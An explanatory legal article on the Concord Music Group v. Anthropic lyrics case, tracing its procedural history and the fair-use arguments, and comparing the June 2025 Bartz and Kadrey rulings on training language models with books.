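# What Judge Eumi Lee's ruling on Claude and song lyrics could mean for other AI copyright lawsuits

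## The lawsuit, the fair-use defense and the orders up to 2025

*Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* is a copyright lawsuit over song lyrics in the federal trial court for the Northern District of California. Eight music publishers brought it in 2023 against Anthropic, which makes the Claude family of AI models. US District Judge Eumi Lee now has to decide whether Anthropic infringed the publishers' copyrights by training Claude on the lyrics of 499 songs, and whether it infringes them again when Claude writes out those lyrics for a user. Anthropic relies heavily on fair use, the defense in US copyright law that excuses some copying without a license.

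Lee heard argument in San Jose on October 21, 2026, but did not rule, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). The article, which summarizes a Reuters report, says the fair-use question could shape dozens of other AI copyright cases. Lee held a further hearing on October 30, covered in Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. No decision had become public by early December.

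### The parties and the two claims

The eight publishers belong to three music groups: Universal, Concord and ABKCO. A song usually carries two copyrights, one in the composition (lyrics and melody) and one in the recording. Music publishers deal in composition copyrights, and this case concerns only the lyrics. The original complaint listed 500 compositions, and the list had shrunk to 499 by the time of Anthropic's *Defendant's Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Leave to File Second Amended Complaint* (2025).

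The sums at stake are modest for AI copyright litigation. A copyright owner who wins can choose statutory damages instead of proving its losses. Congress set these at $750 to $30,000 per infringed work in most cases, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. For 499 works, the maximum is about $75 million. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay book authors $1.5 billion, so the money alone would not explain the attention this case gets.

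The publishers' training claim is about copying that users never see. The publishers think their lyrics got into Claude through Common Crawl, a public archive of scraped web pages, and a second collection called The Pile. In their account, which Lee set out in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025), Common Crawl saved web pages that contained lyrics. Roughly, Anthropic then copied the archive, used a text-extraction tool to remove menus and notices, and trained Claude on the remaining text. If copyright law forbids that copying, Anthropic is liable even if Claude never repeats a line.

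The output claim is about Claude reproducing song lyrics verbatim or nearly so when a user asks for them, which people in the field call regurgitation. In their 2023 complaint, the publishers also gave an example in which nobody had asked for an existing song. When asked for a song about the death of Buddy Holly, Claude returned lines from Don McLean's "American Pie".

Knowing Machines' *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, a short guide to the case, divides the publishers' theory of direct infringement into three acts of copying: the first intake of the data, further copying during fine-tuning (a later round of training), and Claude's output of near-identical text.

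Anthropic defends Claude's training and outputs on different grounds, and a judge could find that the training was lawful but the outputs infringed copyright. In its April 2026 motion, the company argued that training Claude on lyrics is fair use and that users, not Anthropic, cause any lyrics that appear in the outputs, according to *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) by the filing tracker PayAuthors. The publishers had filed their own motion in March, asking Lee to rule that both the training and the outputs infringed and that fair use covers neither, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026).

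### How fair use works

Judges invented fair use in the nineteenth century, and Congress wrote it into section 107 of the Copyright Act in 1976. A court has to weigh at least four factors:

- The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Judges mostly ask here whether the use is transformative, meaning that its purpose or character differs from that of the original work.
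- The nature of the copied work. Copyright protects songs and novels more strongly than factual writing or computer code, so lyrics favor the publishers, though this factor rarely decides a case.
- The amount copied, measured against the whole work and against what the purpose called for. Training normally takes in the whole text. That counts against Anthropic unless it can show that the purpose required it.
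- The effect of the use on the potential market for the work or on the work's value (market harm, for short).

No formula combines the four, and judges who agree about every fact can still come out differently.

The publishers must first show that they hold the rights and that Anthropic copied the lyrics. Anthropic then bears the burden of proving that the copying was fair, so the defense fails if the evidence is evenly balanced. This matters most for market harm, where good evidence is hard for either side to get.

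Most of the argument about the first factor goes back to three Supreme Court decisions. *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994) also concerned lyrics. The rap group 2 Live Crew had recorded a parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", and the Court asked whether such a work merely replaces the original or "adds something new, with a further purpose or different character". The justices held that the more transformative a use is, the less its commercial nature should count against it. They also narrowed the idea of market harm to harm from a substitute, so copyright law offers no remedy for demand a parody may destroy by ridiculing a song. The Court then sent the case back, partly because nobody had submitted evidence about the market for a non-parody rap version, which shows that a defendant who offers no market evidence is taking a risk.

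In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled 6–2 that Google made fair use of about 11,500 lines of code from the Java programming platform. Google had copied the lines so that programmers who knew Java could write software for Android phones. It left them unchanged and used them for the same function as before, but the Court found the use transformative because Google was building a new platform for smartphones. The Court also told judges to consider the public benefits that the copying is likely to produce. Both points help AI developers, who copy whole texts without altering them and use them to build something else. The ruling is less helpful to Anthropic because the Court relied on the code's being functional and far from the core of copyright, while song lyrics are close to that core.

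*Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) was less favorable to copiers. Lynn Goldsmith photographed the musician Prince in 1981, Andy Warhol made silkscreens from the photograph, and in 2016 the Warhol Foundation licensed one to a magazine publisher for a cover. The foundation argued that Warhol had given the picture a new meaning. Seven justices held that a new meaning is not enough by itself. A court must look at the particular use in dispute, which here was licensing a portrait of Prince to a magazine. Goldsmith licensed her own photographs for the same use. If the copy and the original serve much the same purpose and the copying is commercial, the first factor will probably weigh against fair use unless the copier has some other justification.

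Under *Warhol*, a judge must assess each of Anthropic's uses separately. Copying lyrics into a training set is a different use from printing them in a chat window, which looks a lot like what a licensed lyrics website does. So *Warhol* probably weakens Anthropic's defense more for outputs than for training. For training, the outcome depends on how Lee describes the purpose of the copying, and neither *Campbell* nor *Warhol* provides a rule for choosing that description.

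### Summary judgment, and whom a ruling binds

Both sides have asked Lee for summary judgment, which is a decision without a trial. A judge may grant it when there is no genuine dispute about any fact that could change the outcome and the law favors the side that asked. Lee must consider each motion separately, reading the evidence in the way most favorable to the side opposing it, without deciding which witnesses to believe. Both motions can therefore fail, in which case a jury hears the disputed facts. She can also grant partial summary judgment, which might settle whether training is fair use and leave the outputs, or the damages, for trial.

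Fair use suits this procedure better than one might expect of a test that weighs several factors. In *Google v. Oracle*, the Supreme Court treated whether a given set of facts amounts to fair use as a legal question for judges, with juries finding the underlying facts, such as how much the copying hurt sales.

Lee's decision will bind only Anthropic and these publishers. In other cases, her opinion will be persuasive authority, which judges may follow if they like the reasoning but don't have to. The Supreme Court observed in *Camreta v. Greene* (2011) that a federal trial judge's decision does not bind even the same judge in a different case. For example, in June 2025 two other judges in Lee's district ruled on training with books and disagreed about whether competition from AI-written text counts as market harm, according to Fenwick's *Two federal courts rule that reproduction of books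 to train LLMs*.

The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit hears appeals from Lee's court, and its published decisions bind every federal trial judge in California and eight other western states. A trial judge in New York must follow the Second Circuit's decisions but does not have to follow the Ninth Circuit's. Only the Supreme Court can settle the question for the whole country.

### From Tennessee to California

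The publishers first sued in federal court in Nashville on October 18, 2023. In November they asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have restrained Anthropic while the case went on. Anthropic argued that a court in Tennessee had no jurisdiction over it. The Nashville court agreed on June 24, 2024, and transferred the case to California without ruling on the injunction. The publishers renewed their request on August 1, and Lee took over the case from another judge on August 21.

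She heard argument on the injunction in November 2024, and a month later the two sides settled half of it. Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), which Lee signed on January 2 and can enforce, covers guardrails, the filters and training meant to stop a model from reproducing protected text. Anthropic promised to keep its existing guardrails and apply comparable ones to new models. It may change them if they do not become materially less effective. If the publishers find that the guardrails are failing to block lyrics, they can notify Anthropic, which must investigate and reply in writing, either explaining how it will address the problem or stating clearly that it will not act.

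The company admitted no wrongdoing. TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies (Updated)* quotes its earlier statement to the court that any past failure of the guardrails would have been "a 'bug,' not a 'feature'". The agreement required little change from Anthropic, which already had the guardrails in place. It also helped the company, though this became clear only in March. With outputs no longer at issue, the publishers had to show that training by itself was hurting them.

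### The injunction that Lee refused

The rest of the publishers' request was for an order barring Anthropic from training future models on unauthorized copies of their lyrics. Lee denied that part on March 25, 2025, for two reasons.

The first was its breadth. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains that the order would have covered hundreds of thousands of works, including ones the publishers had not yet acquired, and that Anthropic would have had no clear way to tell which lyrics to leave out. Lee wrote of the "enormous and seemingly ever-expanding scope" of the works.

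Her other reason was that the publishers had not shown irreparable harm, which a preliminary injunction requires and which roughly means harm that a later payment cannot repair. The publishers said that Anthropic was damaging their reputations and those of their songwriters. Lee observed that the damage they described, such as lyrics without credit or songs spliced with other text, came mostly from Claude's outputs, which the guardrails agreement had dealt with. The publishers also said that Anthropic was undermining their licensing business, both the existing trade with lyrics websites and a newer market in which AI developers pay for training data. She found no evidence that training had lowered anybody's fees. The publishers could not point to a deal they had lost or had to renegotiate on worse terms, and she noted that lyrics websites offer a different service from Claude and do not compete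 with it.

Judge Lee then turned to fair use, in a passage reproduced in *AI copyright litigation recent legal developments* (Sookman, 2025). She wrote that whether training generative AI on copyrighted material is infringement or fair use was "an open question". The publishers were in effect asking her "to define the contours of a licensing market for AI training" before anyone had established that developers needed a license, and she declined.

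The argument over lost licensing fees is circular in every case about training. An unpaid fee is a loss to the publisher only if training is infringement, because a developer needs no license for fair use. A court that either counts or refuses to count lost training fees as market harm under the fourth fair-use factor has therefore already assumed part of the answer. Lee did not try to resolve this problem in March 2025. She said only that she would not grant extraordinary relief based on licensing rights that nobody had yet established.

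The 2025 order is a poor guide to how Lee will rule on fair use, because she decided it on irreparable harm and never reached the merits. The publishers had to prove that harm, and Lee found their written statements repetitive and unspecific, whereas Anthropic has to prove fair use. The publishers' motion failed because of a gap in the evidence about the licensing market, and if that gap remains, it could hurt Anthropic.

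### Who answers for what users do

On March 26, 2025, a day after refusing the injunction, Lee dismissed three of the publishers' four counts and gave them 30 days to amend them. Anthropic had not asked her to dismiss the fourth count, direct infringement, which covers Anthropic's own copying.

Two of the three counts were for secondary liability, which holds a defendant responsible for someone else's infringement. A contributory infringer knows of the infringement and materially contributes to it or induces it. A vicarious infringer profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to supervise. Both require that someone actually infringed, but the publishers had described only unnamed users who might ask Claude for lyrics. At the hearing, the publishers appeared to concede that they or their investigators had typed the prompts for at least some of their examples. Lee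 did not decide whether such prompts could meet the requirement. In the third count, the publishers accused Anthropic of removing copyright management information, meaning the title, author and copyright notice attached to a work.

The publishers filed a more detailed complaint in April, and Anthropic again moved to dismiss the same three counts. This time Lee, of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, denied the motion on all three, in a decision dated October 6, 2025. She relied largely on the publishers' allegations about Claude's guardrails. They alleged that Anthropic had built the guardrails after detecting specific cases of Claude reproducing their lyrics, and had collected users' prompts and Claude's answers to improve them. They also alleged that Anthropic was notified each time a request for lyrics triggered the guardrails, and that it had studied how users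 got around them. Lee reasoned that if all this was true, Anthropic knew about specific infringements. That reasoning is awkward for developers, because monitoring a model more closely for regurgitation gives plaintiffs stronger evidence that the developer knew about it.

On vicarious liability, Lee accepted the argument that Anthropic earns money each time a user asks for lyrics and again each time Claude supplies them. On the missing copyright notices, the publishers alleged that Anthropic's cofounders had compared two text-extraction tools, jusText and Newspaper, and picked Newspaper because it removed the notices more thoroughly. Some of those cofounders had also discussed in a 2020 research paper how much text large models memorize. Lee could infer from this that the company had reason to know that removing the notices would conceal its copying.

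Lee made no finding of fact on these points, because a judge who rules on a motion to dismiss has to take the complaint's factual allegations as true. When Anthropic told her that the allegations about its knowledge were false, she replied that it could raise the point later. It may never need to, because the publishers moved to abandon both secondary-liability counts for good in Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III with Prejudice* (2026), filed on April 20. Anthropic had declined to sign a joint request to drop them, and the publishers wrote that they would ask Lee's permission if it kept refusing. Without those counts, the output claim depends on showing that Anthropic itself does the copying when Claude prints a lyric, a requirement that copyright lawyers call volitional conduct.

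### The piracy claim that Lee kept out

In the summer of 2025 the publishers tried to widen the case. Judge William Alsup's rulings in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the book authors' suit, had described how Anthropic downloaded books from two pirate libraries, LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror, over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system whose users normally upload pieces of a file to others while downloading it. The publishers alleged that the downloads included lyric and sheet-music collections containing their songs. On August 11 they asked to add the downloads to their existing claims and to bring new claims over the uploading, according to PayAuthors' *Judge denies music publishers' request to add BitTorrent claims* (2026). In September Susan van Keulen, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, ordered Anthropic to give the publishers the text and metadata of both collections,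 according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Anthropic to give music publishers the text and metadata* (2026).

Anthropic objected that the request came eight months after the deadline for amendments, and called it a "bait and switch" because it conflicted with the publishers' earlier position. In August 2024 the company had asked the court to treat the lyrics case and *Bartz* as related. The publishers had resisted, arguing that the two suits involved "different sources of data" because the book authors were complaining about pirate libraries, while their own complaint was about Common Crawl, YouTube, social media and licensed lyrics services. To support that argument, they had cited the pages of the authors' complaint that described the pirate libraries and BitTorrent.

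Lee refused the amendment on October 8, 2025, two days after her decision on secondary liability. Her written order gives no reasons, but Miller (2025), in *Anthropic won't face US claims over shadow libraries from music publishers*, reported that she had explained her decision in court, telling the publishers, "I don't see any diligence." Her refusal was about timing, and she did not decide whether the downloads were lawful. *No Bartz II* (2025), a post on the AI copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, predicted that the publishers would also be unable to raise the piracy claim in a separate suit, but they filed one in January 2026.

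Because of that refusal, Van Keulen then barred the publishers from questioning Anthropic's witnesses about torrenting or, with narrow exceptions, about where the company got its datasets. In a later order, quoted in Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Administrative Motion to Consider Whether Cases Should Be Related* (2026), she wrote that Lee had made clear that the "method of collection" was not at issue. She also sided with Anthropic on outputs, ruling that because the publishers meant to show that the guardrails had failed in the publishers' own tests, they had to disclose how many of their prompts had failed to produce lyrics.

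The piracy ruling matters outside the music business because it isolates the training question. In a case involving a pirate library, a court can penalize a developer for how it got the books and never decide whether training on them was wrong. Even if the court does reach training, the piracy may affect how it views the developer's purpose. Piracy isn't part of the case before Lee, so if she rules against Anthropic on the training claim, it will have to be because copying lyrics to train a commercial model is not fair use. Other plaintiffs can use that reasoning against a company that never used a pirate site. A ruling for Anthropic would be a little easier to get around, since a plaintiff with evidence of piracy could point out that Lee never considered any.

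The separation isn't perfect, since Van Keulen let the publishers ask whether and how Anthropic used LibGen to train its models or build its guardrails, and whether it had a license for any given dataset. She barred questions about Pirate Library Mirror, partly because Anthropic had stated that it never trained a commercial Claude model on that collection.

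## June 2025: two judges rule on training with books and disagree about market harm

Judges William Alsup and Vince Chhabria, both from Lee's district, ruled two days apart in June 2025. In both cases, an AI company had downloaded the authors' books from pirate libraries and used them to train language models, and the company won on the training itself. The judges agreed that training is transformative, but they treated the piracy and market harm differently.

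### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

Alsup ruled first, on June 23, in *Order on Fair Use* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). The novelist Andrea Bartz and the nonfiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson had sued Anthropic in August 2024. By then the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, mostly from LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror. In 2024 it changed its method and hired Tom Turvey, a former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, whose team bought millions of print books, many of them used. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

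Anthropic kept the pirated and scanned files in one central library, which it intended to hold "forever". Engineers copied selected books from the library into a training set, removed page numbers and headers, and converted the text into numbers called tokens, which the training process copied many times. The authors argued that the finished model also contained a compressed copy of every book. Alsup accepted this for the sake of argument, including the claim that the model could reproduce books almost verbatim. This didn't help the authors, because software filtered what the model showed the public, and they never alleged that Claude had given a user an infringing copy.

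Anthropic said it had copied the books for a single use, training. Alsup relied on *Warhol* to separate that use from building the library, and he also treated the library's pirated and purchased books differently.

He called the training "quintessentially transformative" and compared the model to a reader who hopes to become a writer. He found it reasonable to copy whole books because a model needs billions of words, and especially reasonable because none of the copied text reached the public. The ruling covers training copies made from both pirated and scanned books.

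The scans of purchased books were fair for the narrower reason that Anthropic had only changed the books' format. It had paid for each copy, destroyed the paper original, and kept the digital replacement within the company.

Alsup found that all four fair use factors weighed against Anthropic's pirated library. Anthropic had kept books even after deciding never to train on them, so he did not accept training as a justification for the library. Each pirated copy also took the place of one that Anthropic could have bought.

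Alsup left it to a trial to decide the damages for the pirated library and whether the infringement was willful. He did not rule on copies that engineers made from the library for purposes other than training, because Anthropic had disclosed too little about them. He also doubted that a company could ever justify pirating a book that was on sale, even if it trained on the book immediately and then deleted it, but he didn't need to decide that.

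### *Kadrey v. Meta*

Chhabria's ruling followed on June 25, in *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz, had sued Meta over its Llama models. Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on book licenses but found the negotiations difficult. Publishers generally did not hold the rights to license books for AI training, and only one gave Meta a price. In spring 2023, after the question reached Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on books it had already downloaded from LibGen, and it later gave up on licensing. It eventually downloaded at least 666 copies of the plaintiffs' books.

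On the first factor, Chhabria called the training "highly transformative" because people read novels for entertainment or education and use Llama to edit emails, translate or write code. Meta expected generative AI to bring in $460 billion to $1.4 trillion in revenue over ten years, but he found that the commercial purpose did not outweigh the difference in use. Unlike Alsup, he declined to judge the downloading separately. In his view, Meta downloaded the books to train Llama, and a court must assess the downloading in light of that purpose.

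The second factor favored the authors. Meta argued that it had extracted only statistics about language, such as word order and frequency. Chhabria answered that writers express themselves through word order and word choice, so the statistics came from the creative expression that copyright protects. The third factor favored Meta, because a whole book trains a model better than half of one. The fourth also favored Meta, but only because the authors had failed to prove their case.

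| Factor | *Bartz*: training | *Bartz*: scans of purchased books | *Bartz*: pirated library | *Kadrey*: downloading and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | For fair use | For | Against | For |
| Nature of the work | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| Amount copied | For | For | Against | For |
| Market harm | For | Neutral | Against | For, on the evidence submitted |
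| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use | Fair use |

Chhabria wrote that his ruling bound only the thirteen authors and did not establish that Meta's training was lawful. He thought that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in most cases. He also dismissed the warning that rulings against developers would halt AI development, reasoning that a developer that loses on fair use can usually continue by paying for a license.

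### No infringing output in either case

Neither judge had to rule on a model that outputs copyrighted text to its users. Alsup wrote that if Claude's outputs had been infringing, the "Authors would have a different case", and that they remained free to bring one. In *Kadrey*, Meta's expert tried to force Llama to regurgitate the authors' books and never got more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of them. The authors' expert got that many in 60 percent of her tests, using the Llama model most prone to regurgitation. Chhabria said a model able to produce significant portions of the books would threaten their market, because "people would read those outputs instead".

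That 50-word limit means much less for songs, because 50 words is a negligible part of a novel but can be an entire chorus. Chhabria noted that even a short excerpt may matter if it is the heart of a work.

### How market dilution works

Chhabria described three ways in which training might harm the market for a book. First, the model might regurgitate the book, which Llama did not do. Second, the author might lose a fee for licensing the book as training data. Both judges refused to count that loss. Chhabria found the argument circular, the same problem Lee had met in the injunction dispute. Alsup assumed that a market for training licenses could develop but held that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to it.

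The third possibility was market dilution. Chhabria's argument for it runs roughly as follows:

1. Training on copyrighted books makes a model better at writing, particularly at writing long texts.
2. People can then use the model to produce enormous numbers of books with very little time or creativity.
3. These books don't copy any particular original closely enough to infringe, but some readers buy them instead of books by human authors. Others never find the human authors' books, because the new ones have filled the stores.
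4. Authors earn less and have less reason to write, which is the harm that copyright exists to prevent.

He thought the damage would vary a lot by type of work. A reader who wants gardening advice or a news report may not care who wrote it, so those markets are vulnerable. Typical romance and spy novels might suffer too. People buy memoirs because of who wrote them, and readers look for famous novelists by name. He wrote that AI-generated books probably wouldn't hurt Agatha Christie's sales but could keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed.

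On the first step in the list, Chhabria said that the right comparison is with a world in which developers trained their models without copyrighted books, rather than a world without language models. If a model trained only on out-of-copyright books could flood the market just as well, then copying the copyrighted books did no extra damage. He thought this unlikely, given the evidence that models improve with more and better text.

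### Why it failed in *Kadrey*

The authors had hardly made the argument, which appeared neither in their complaint nor in their own motion for summary judgment. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) reports that Chhabria himself repeatedly asked at the hearing whether AI content could flood the market. The authors offered little in reply beyond a few paragraphs in an expert report, which cited articles about AI-generated books on Amazon.

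Chhabria found no evidence that Llama, as opposed to some other model, could write such books. He also noted that no one had explained whether the books on Amazon competed with Silverman's memoir or Rachel Louise Snyder's study of domestic violence, or how many sales they had taken, and that the plaintiffs had not compared their prospects with and without Meta's copying.

Meta's expert found no discernible effect on the authors' sales shortly after Llama 3 was released. This evidence was fairly weak because it covered only a short period and revealed little about the effects of future models. Meta had to prove fair use, but once it had produced some evidence, the authors needed some of their own. They asked Chhabria to infer the harm, as an appeals court in New York had done in a case against the Internet Archive, which lent out complete digital copies of books. He refused because harm from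 free copies of a book is obvious, whereas harm from dilution depends on a long series of assumptions about what people will write with Llama and what readers will buy.

Still, he set a low bar for getting past summary judgment, since any evidence of dilution that a jury could have relied on would have sent the market-harm question to trial. He predicted that in future cases dilution "will often cause plaintiffs to decisively win the fourth factor", and with it the whole fair-use dispute. He reasoned that courts had seldom needed to consider dilution because a typical fair-use case involves one new work that competes a little with one old one, and no earlier technology that copied books could also write millions of competing books.

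Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) describes Chhabria's statement that most training is probably illegal as dicta, meaning remarks a judge did not need to make to decide the case. That seems right, because Meta would have won whether or not dilution counts. Another judge can therefore set the theory aside without disputing the result.

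### The schoolchildren comparison

Alsup had rejected the same argument two days earlier. He assumed that Claude would cause an explosion of competing works but held that this made no legal difference. He compared the authors' complaint to objecting to "training schoolchildren to write well", which would also produce more competition. Copyright law, he reasoned, promotes original writing and does not protect authors from competition.

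Chhabria called the comparison "inapt", because a child taught to write does not become a product that lets one person generate countless books.

Under Alsup's view, even strong evidence of dilution is irrelevant and a judge can decide the point without a jury, whereas under Chhabria's view the outcome of the whole case may depend on that evidence.

Scholars had argued about dilution before either judge ruled. The law professor Matthew Sag raised the main objection to it in *Fairness and Fair Use in Generative AI* (2024), and a group of intellectual property professors also made it to Chhabria in a brief supporting Meta. They argued that harm from a model's outputs should count only when the outputs themselves infringe. Copyright leaves ideas, genres and styles free for anyone to use, so a novelist can't stop someone else from writing a similar thriller. The objection is that dilution would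 let her charge a developer for competition she has no right to prevent.

The objection has some support in Ninth Circuit law. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a game company copied Sega's code to learn how to make cartridges that worked on Sega's console. Its games then competed with Sega's, and the appeals court treated that competition as legitimate. Alsup cited the case for this point.

Chhabria replied that Accolade had copied the code to learn how the console worked, and its games did not benefit from Sega's creative expression. Language models do benefit from the expression in the books they train on. He also argued that the Supreme Court's focus on substitutes in *Campbell* helps authors, because someone who buys an AI-written romance novel instead of a human one has substituted one book for the other, even if the AI-written one copies nothing.

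His answer to *Sega* is good but incomplete. A model writing a new thriller uses largely style and technique from the thousands it was trained on, and Chhabria agreed elsewhere in his opinion that copyright does not protect style. The schoolchildren comparison is also incomplete, because a child who reads a book makes no copy of it, while a developer copies it repeatedly. Section 107 requires courts deciding whether to excuse that copying to consider its effect on the market for the work, and the text does not say that only infringing competition counts. Chhabria's position therefore seems to fit the wording of the statute better, though Alsup's seems closer to the usual understanding of what copyright protects. No appeals court had settled the matter when the two judges ruled.

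The US Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress, had already sided with the dilution theory in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3: Generative AI Training*, a report it released in pre-publication form on May 9, 2025. The Office admitted that dilution was "uncharted territory" but thought the fourth factor's wording was broad enough to include it, given how quickly AI can produce competing work. It used romance novels as an example and also mentioned the dilution of royalty pools, a particular worry in music, where streaming services divide revenue among the songs people play.

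The Office went further than Chhabria on licensing, saying that lost fees should count against developers where they could realistically license works for training. It expected some training uses to be fair and others not. Courts don't have to follow the report, and neither Alsup nor Chhabria cited it.

### The $1.5 billion settlement

After the *Bartz* ruling, Anthropic faced a trial over the pirated library. In July 2025 Alsup let the authors represent a class of copyright owners whose books were in the two pirate collections. The class eventually covered 482,460 works. At the statutory maximum of $150,000 for each willful infringement, damages would come to about $72 billion. A jury was unlikely to award that much, but Anthropic could hardly ignore the risk.

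In August, the two sides agreed that Anthropic would pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work before fees and costs, which is four times the usual statutory minimum. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, gave final approval in an order filed on July 20, 2026 (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*). By mid-April, copyright owners had filed claims for 91.3 percent of the works. They gave up legal claims over Anthropic's past downloading of those books and its past training on them, but kept any claims over Claude's outputs and over the company's conduct from August 25, 2025 onward.

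The settlement also kept the Ninth Circuit from reviewing Alsup's fair-use ruling. A party normally can't appeal until there is a final judgment. Anthropic had asked for an early appeal on the pirated library, but Alsup refused, according to Mondaq's *District Court Refuses to Certify Fair Use Decision for Early Appellate Review*. The company had also asked the Ninth Circuit to review his class certification, and that request was still pending when the parties settled. The authors had lost on training and could have appealed after the trial, but the settlement released those claims too.

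Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people have appealed the settlement's approval. Such appeals usually concern whether a deal is fair to class members, so they are unlikely to produce a decision on training. Alsup's opinion therefore remains only persuasive authority, which other courts don't have to follow.

### *Kadrey* in late 2026

*Kadrey* is ongoing. The authors also say that Meta distributed their books to strangers while downloading them over BitTorrent, a claim neither side had asked Chhabria to rule on in 2025. Meta now argues that any uploading was "part-and-parcel" of a fair use, according to Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can’t Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta’s Seeding Defense*. The parties' June statement, *Kadrey v. Meta Joint Case Management* (2026), also lists contributory infringement and class certification among the open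 issues.

That month the authors asked Chhabria to let them appeal early, but only on whether the downloading was fair use. They did not seek review of his finding that they lacked evidence of dilution (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Kadrey asks Judge Chhabria to certify for interlocutory appeal to 9th Circuit*, 2026). He refused in July. In his order, he called the downloading question difficult and conceded that Alsup "makes a good point" about it (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Chhabria denies Kadrey book authors' motion to seek an interlocutory appeal*, 2026). But he expected a final judgment soon in at least one of his cases against Meta, and he wanted the Ninth Circuit to receive all the training issues together in a "tidy package".

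Chhabria won't hear the next round of motions until February 25, 2027. A related suit by Entrepreneur Media is due for trial on May 3, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026). In October 2026 he took over three more suits by authors against Meta, as PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard author suits against Meta* (2026) reports. His 2025 ruling does not bind these newer plaintiffs, so any who challenge the training can try to supply the evidence of market dilution that the first thirteen plaintiffs lacked.

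### What the two rulings left for Lee

Lee can follow either judge on dilution, or neither. If she agrees with Alsup, the publishers' evidence of dilution won't matter. If she agrees with Chhabria, she will have to examine that evidence closely, and his opinion is of limited help with lyrics. He discussed novels, news and gardening books, which people buy to read. Most people encounter lyrics as part of a song, so Lee would first have to decide what market AI-written lyrics might dilute. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) concluded from *Kadrey* that later plaintiffs would have to tailor their claims to their kind of work and its market, giving musical compositions as one example.

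The publishers also allege that Claude gives users the copied text, which the book authors did not allege. Both judges relied on the absence of such output when they excused the copying of entire books and when they found no direct substitute for those books. Neither said what the result would be if a model did reproduce its training text. Lee might follow *Warhol*, treat the outputs as separate infringements and still find the training fair, or she might decide that a model's ability to reproduce lyrics makes the training itself harder to excuse.

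## March to September 2026: the arguments about training Claude on lyrics

Nine months after the two book rulings, the music publishers and Anthropic began arguing the same questions about lyrics before Lee. The publishers filed their motion on March 23, 2026, and Anthropic filed its own on April 20 and corrected it two days later. The publishers replied on August 17, and Anthropic made the last filing on September 8. Anthropic wanted Lee to agree with both earlier judges that training is transformative, and with Alsup that dilution doesn't count. The publishers tried to supply the evidence of market harm that Chhabria had found lacking in *Kadrey*. Trade groups, law professors and a civil liberties organization also filed friend-of-the-court briefs, in which people outside a case advise the judge.

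### What Anthropic used the lyrics for

In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the publishers argued that Lee should consider only what Anthropic did with their lyrics, not the rest of the training data. They said Anthropic copied the lyrics so that Claude could print them for users, work them into remixes, and write new lyrics that compete with the originals. They argued that this use is not transformative because song lyrics already serve those purposes. They also said Anthropic's internal records proved that it had wanted Claude to answer requests for lyrics.

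Anthropic described a single, much broader use. In its September brief, the company said that building a general-purpose model required essentially all the text publicly available on the internet, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026). It also said that it had not sought out lyrics and that they were a tiny fraction of the hundreds of billions of words it gathered. The news site PYMNTS, citing Reuters, quotes Anthropic as saying that the lyrics served to "help Claude understand human language". In April the company had compared training to a person reading and rereading books, poems and lyrics and absorbing their themes and style, according to Complete Music Update's *Universal Music has shot itself in the foot over AI fair use* (2026).

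Anthropic added that it could hardly have trained Claude to supply lyrics, since they are already free online and Claude has guardrails against reproducing them. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association that filed jointly with two other groups, similarly argued that a searchable database would deliver lyrics on request with far less computing power.

If Lee accepts Anthropic's description, the first fair use factor will almost certainly favor the company, as it did in both book cases. It will probably go against Anthropic if she accepts the publishers' description, in which Claude takes in lyrics and produces lyrics. She could reach either result without resolving any dispute about how Claude works.

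Both sides relied on *Warhol*'s instruction to look at the particular use in dispute. The publishers accused Alsup and Chhabria of ignoring it by asking what text in general does for a model rather than what the plaintiffs' own books did. Anthropic answered that the publishers themselves blurred separate uses by treating training and outputs as one.

Under *Warhol*, courts also judge purpose objectively, by what the copier did with the work rather than what it intended. The publishers used this against Anthropic's stated aim of teaching Claude how language works, but it also weakens their own reliance on internal records, which are largely evidence of intent. Intent aside, Anthropic put lyrics and everything else through one process to produce one model, which can write lyrics among many other things. For the training copies, Anthropic's description seems closer to the facts.

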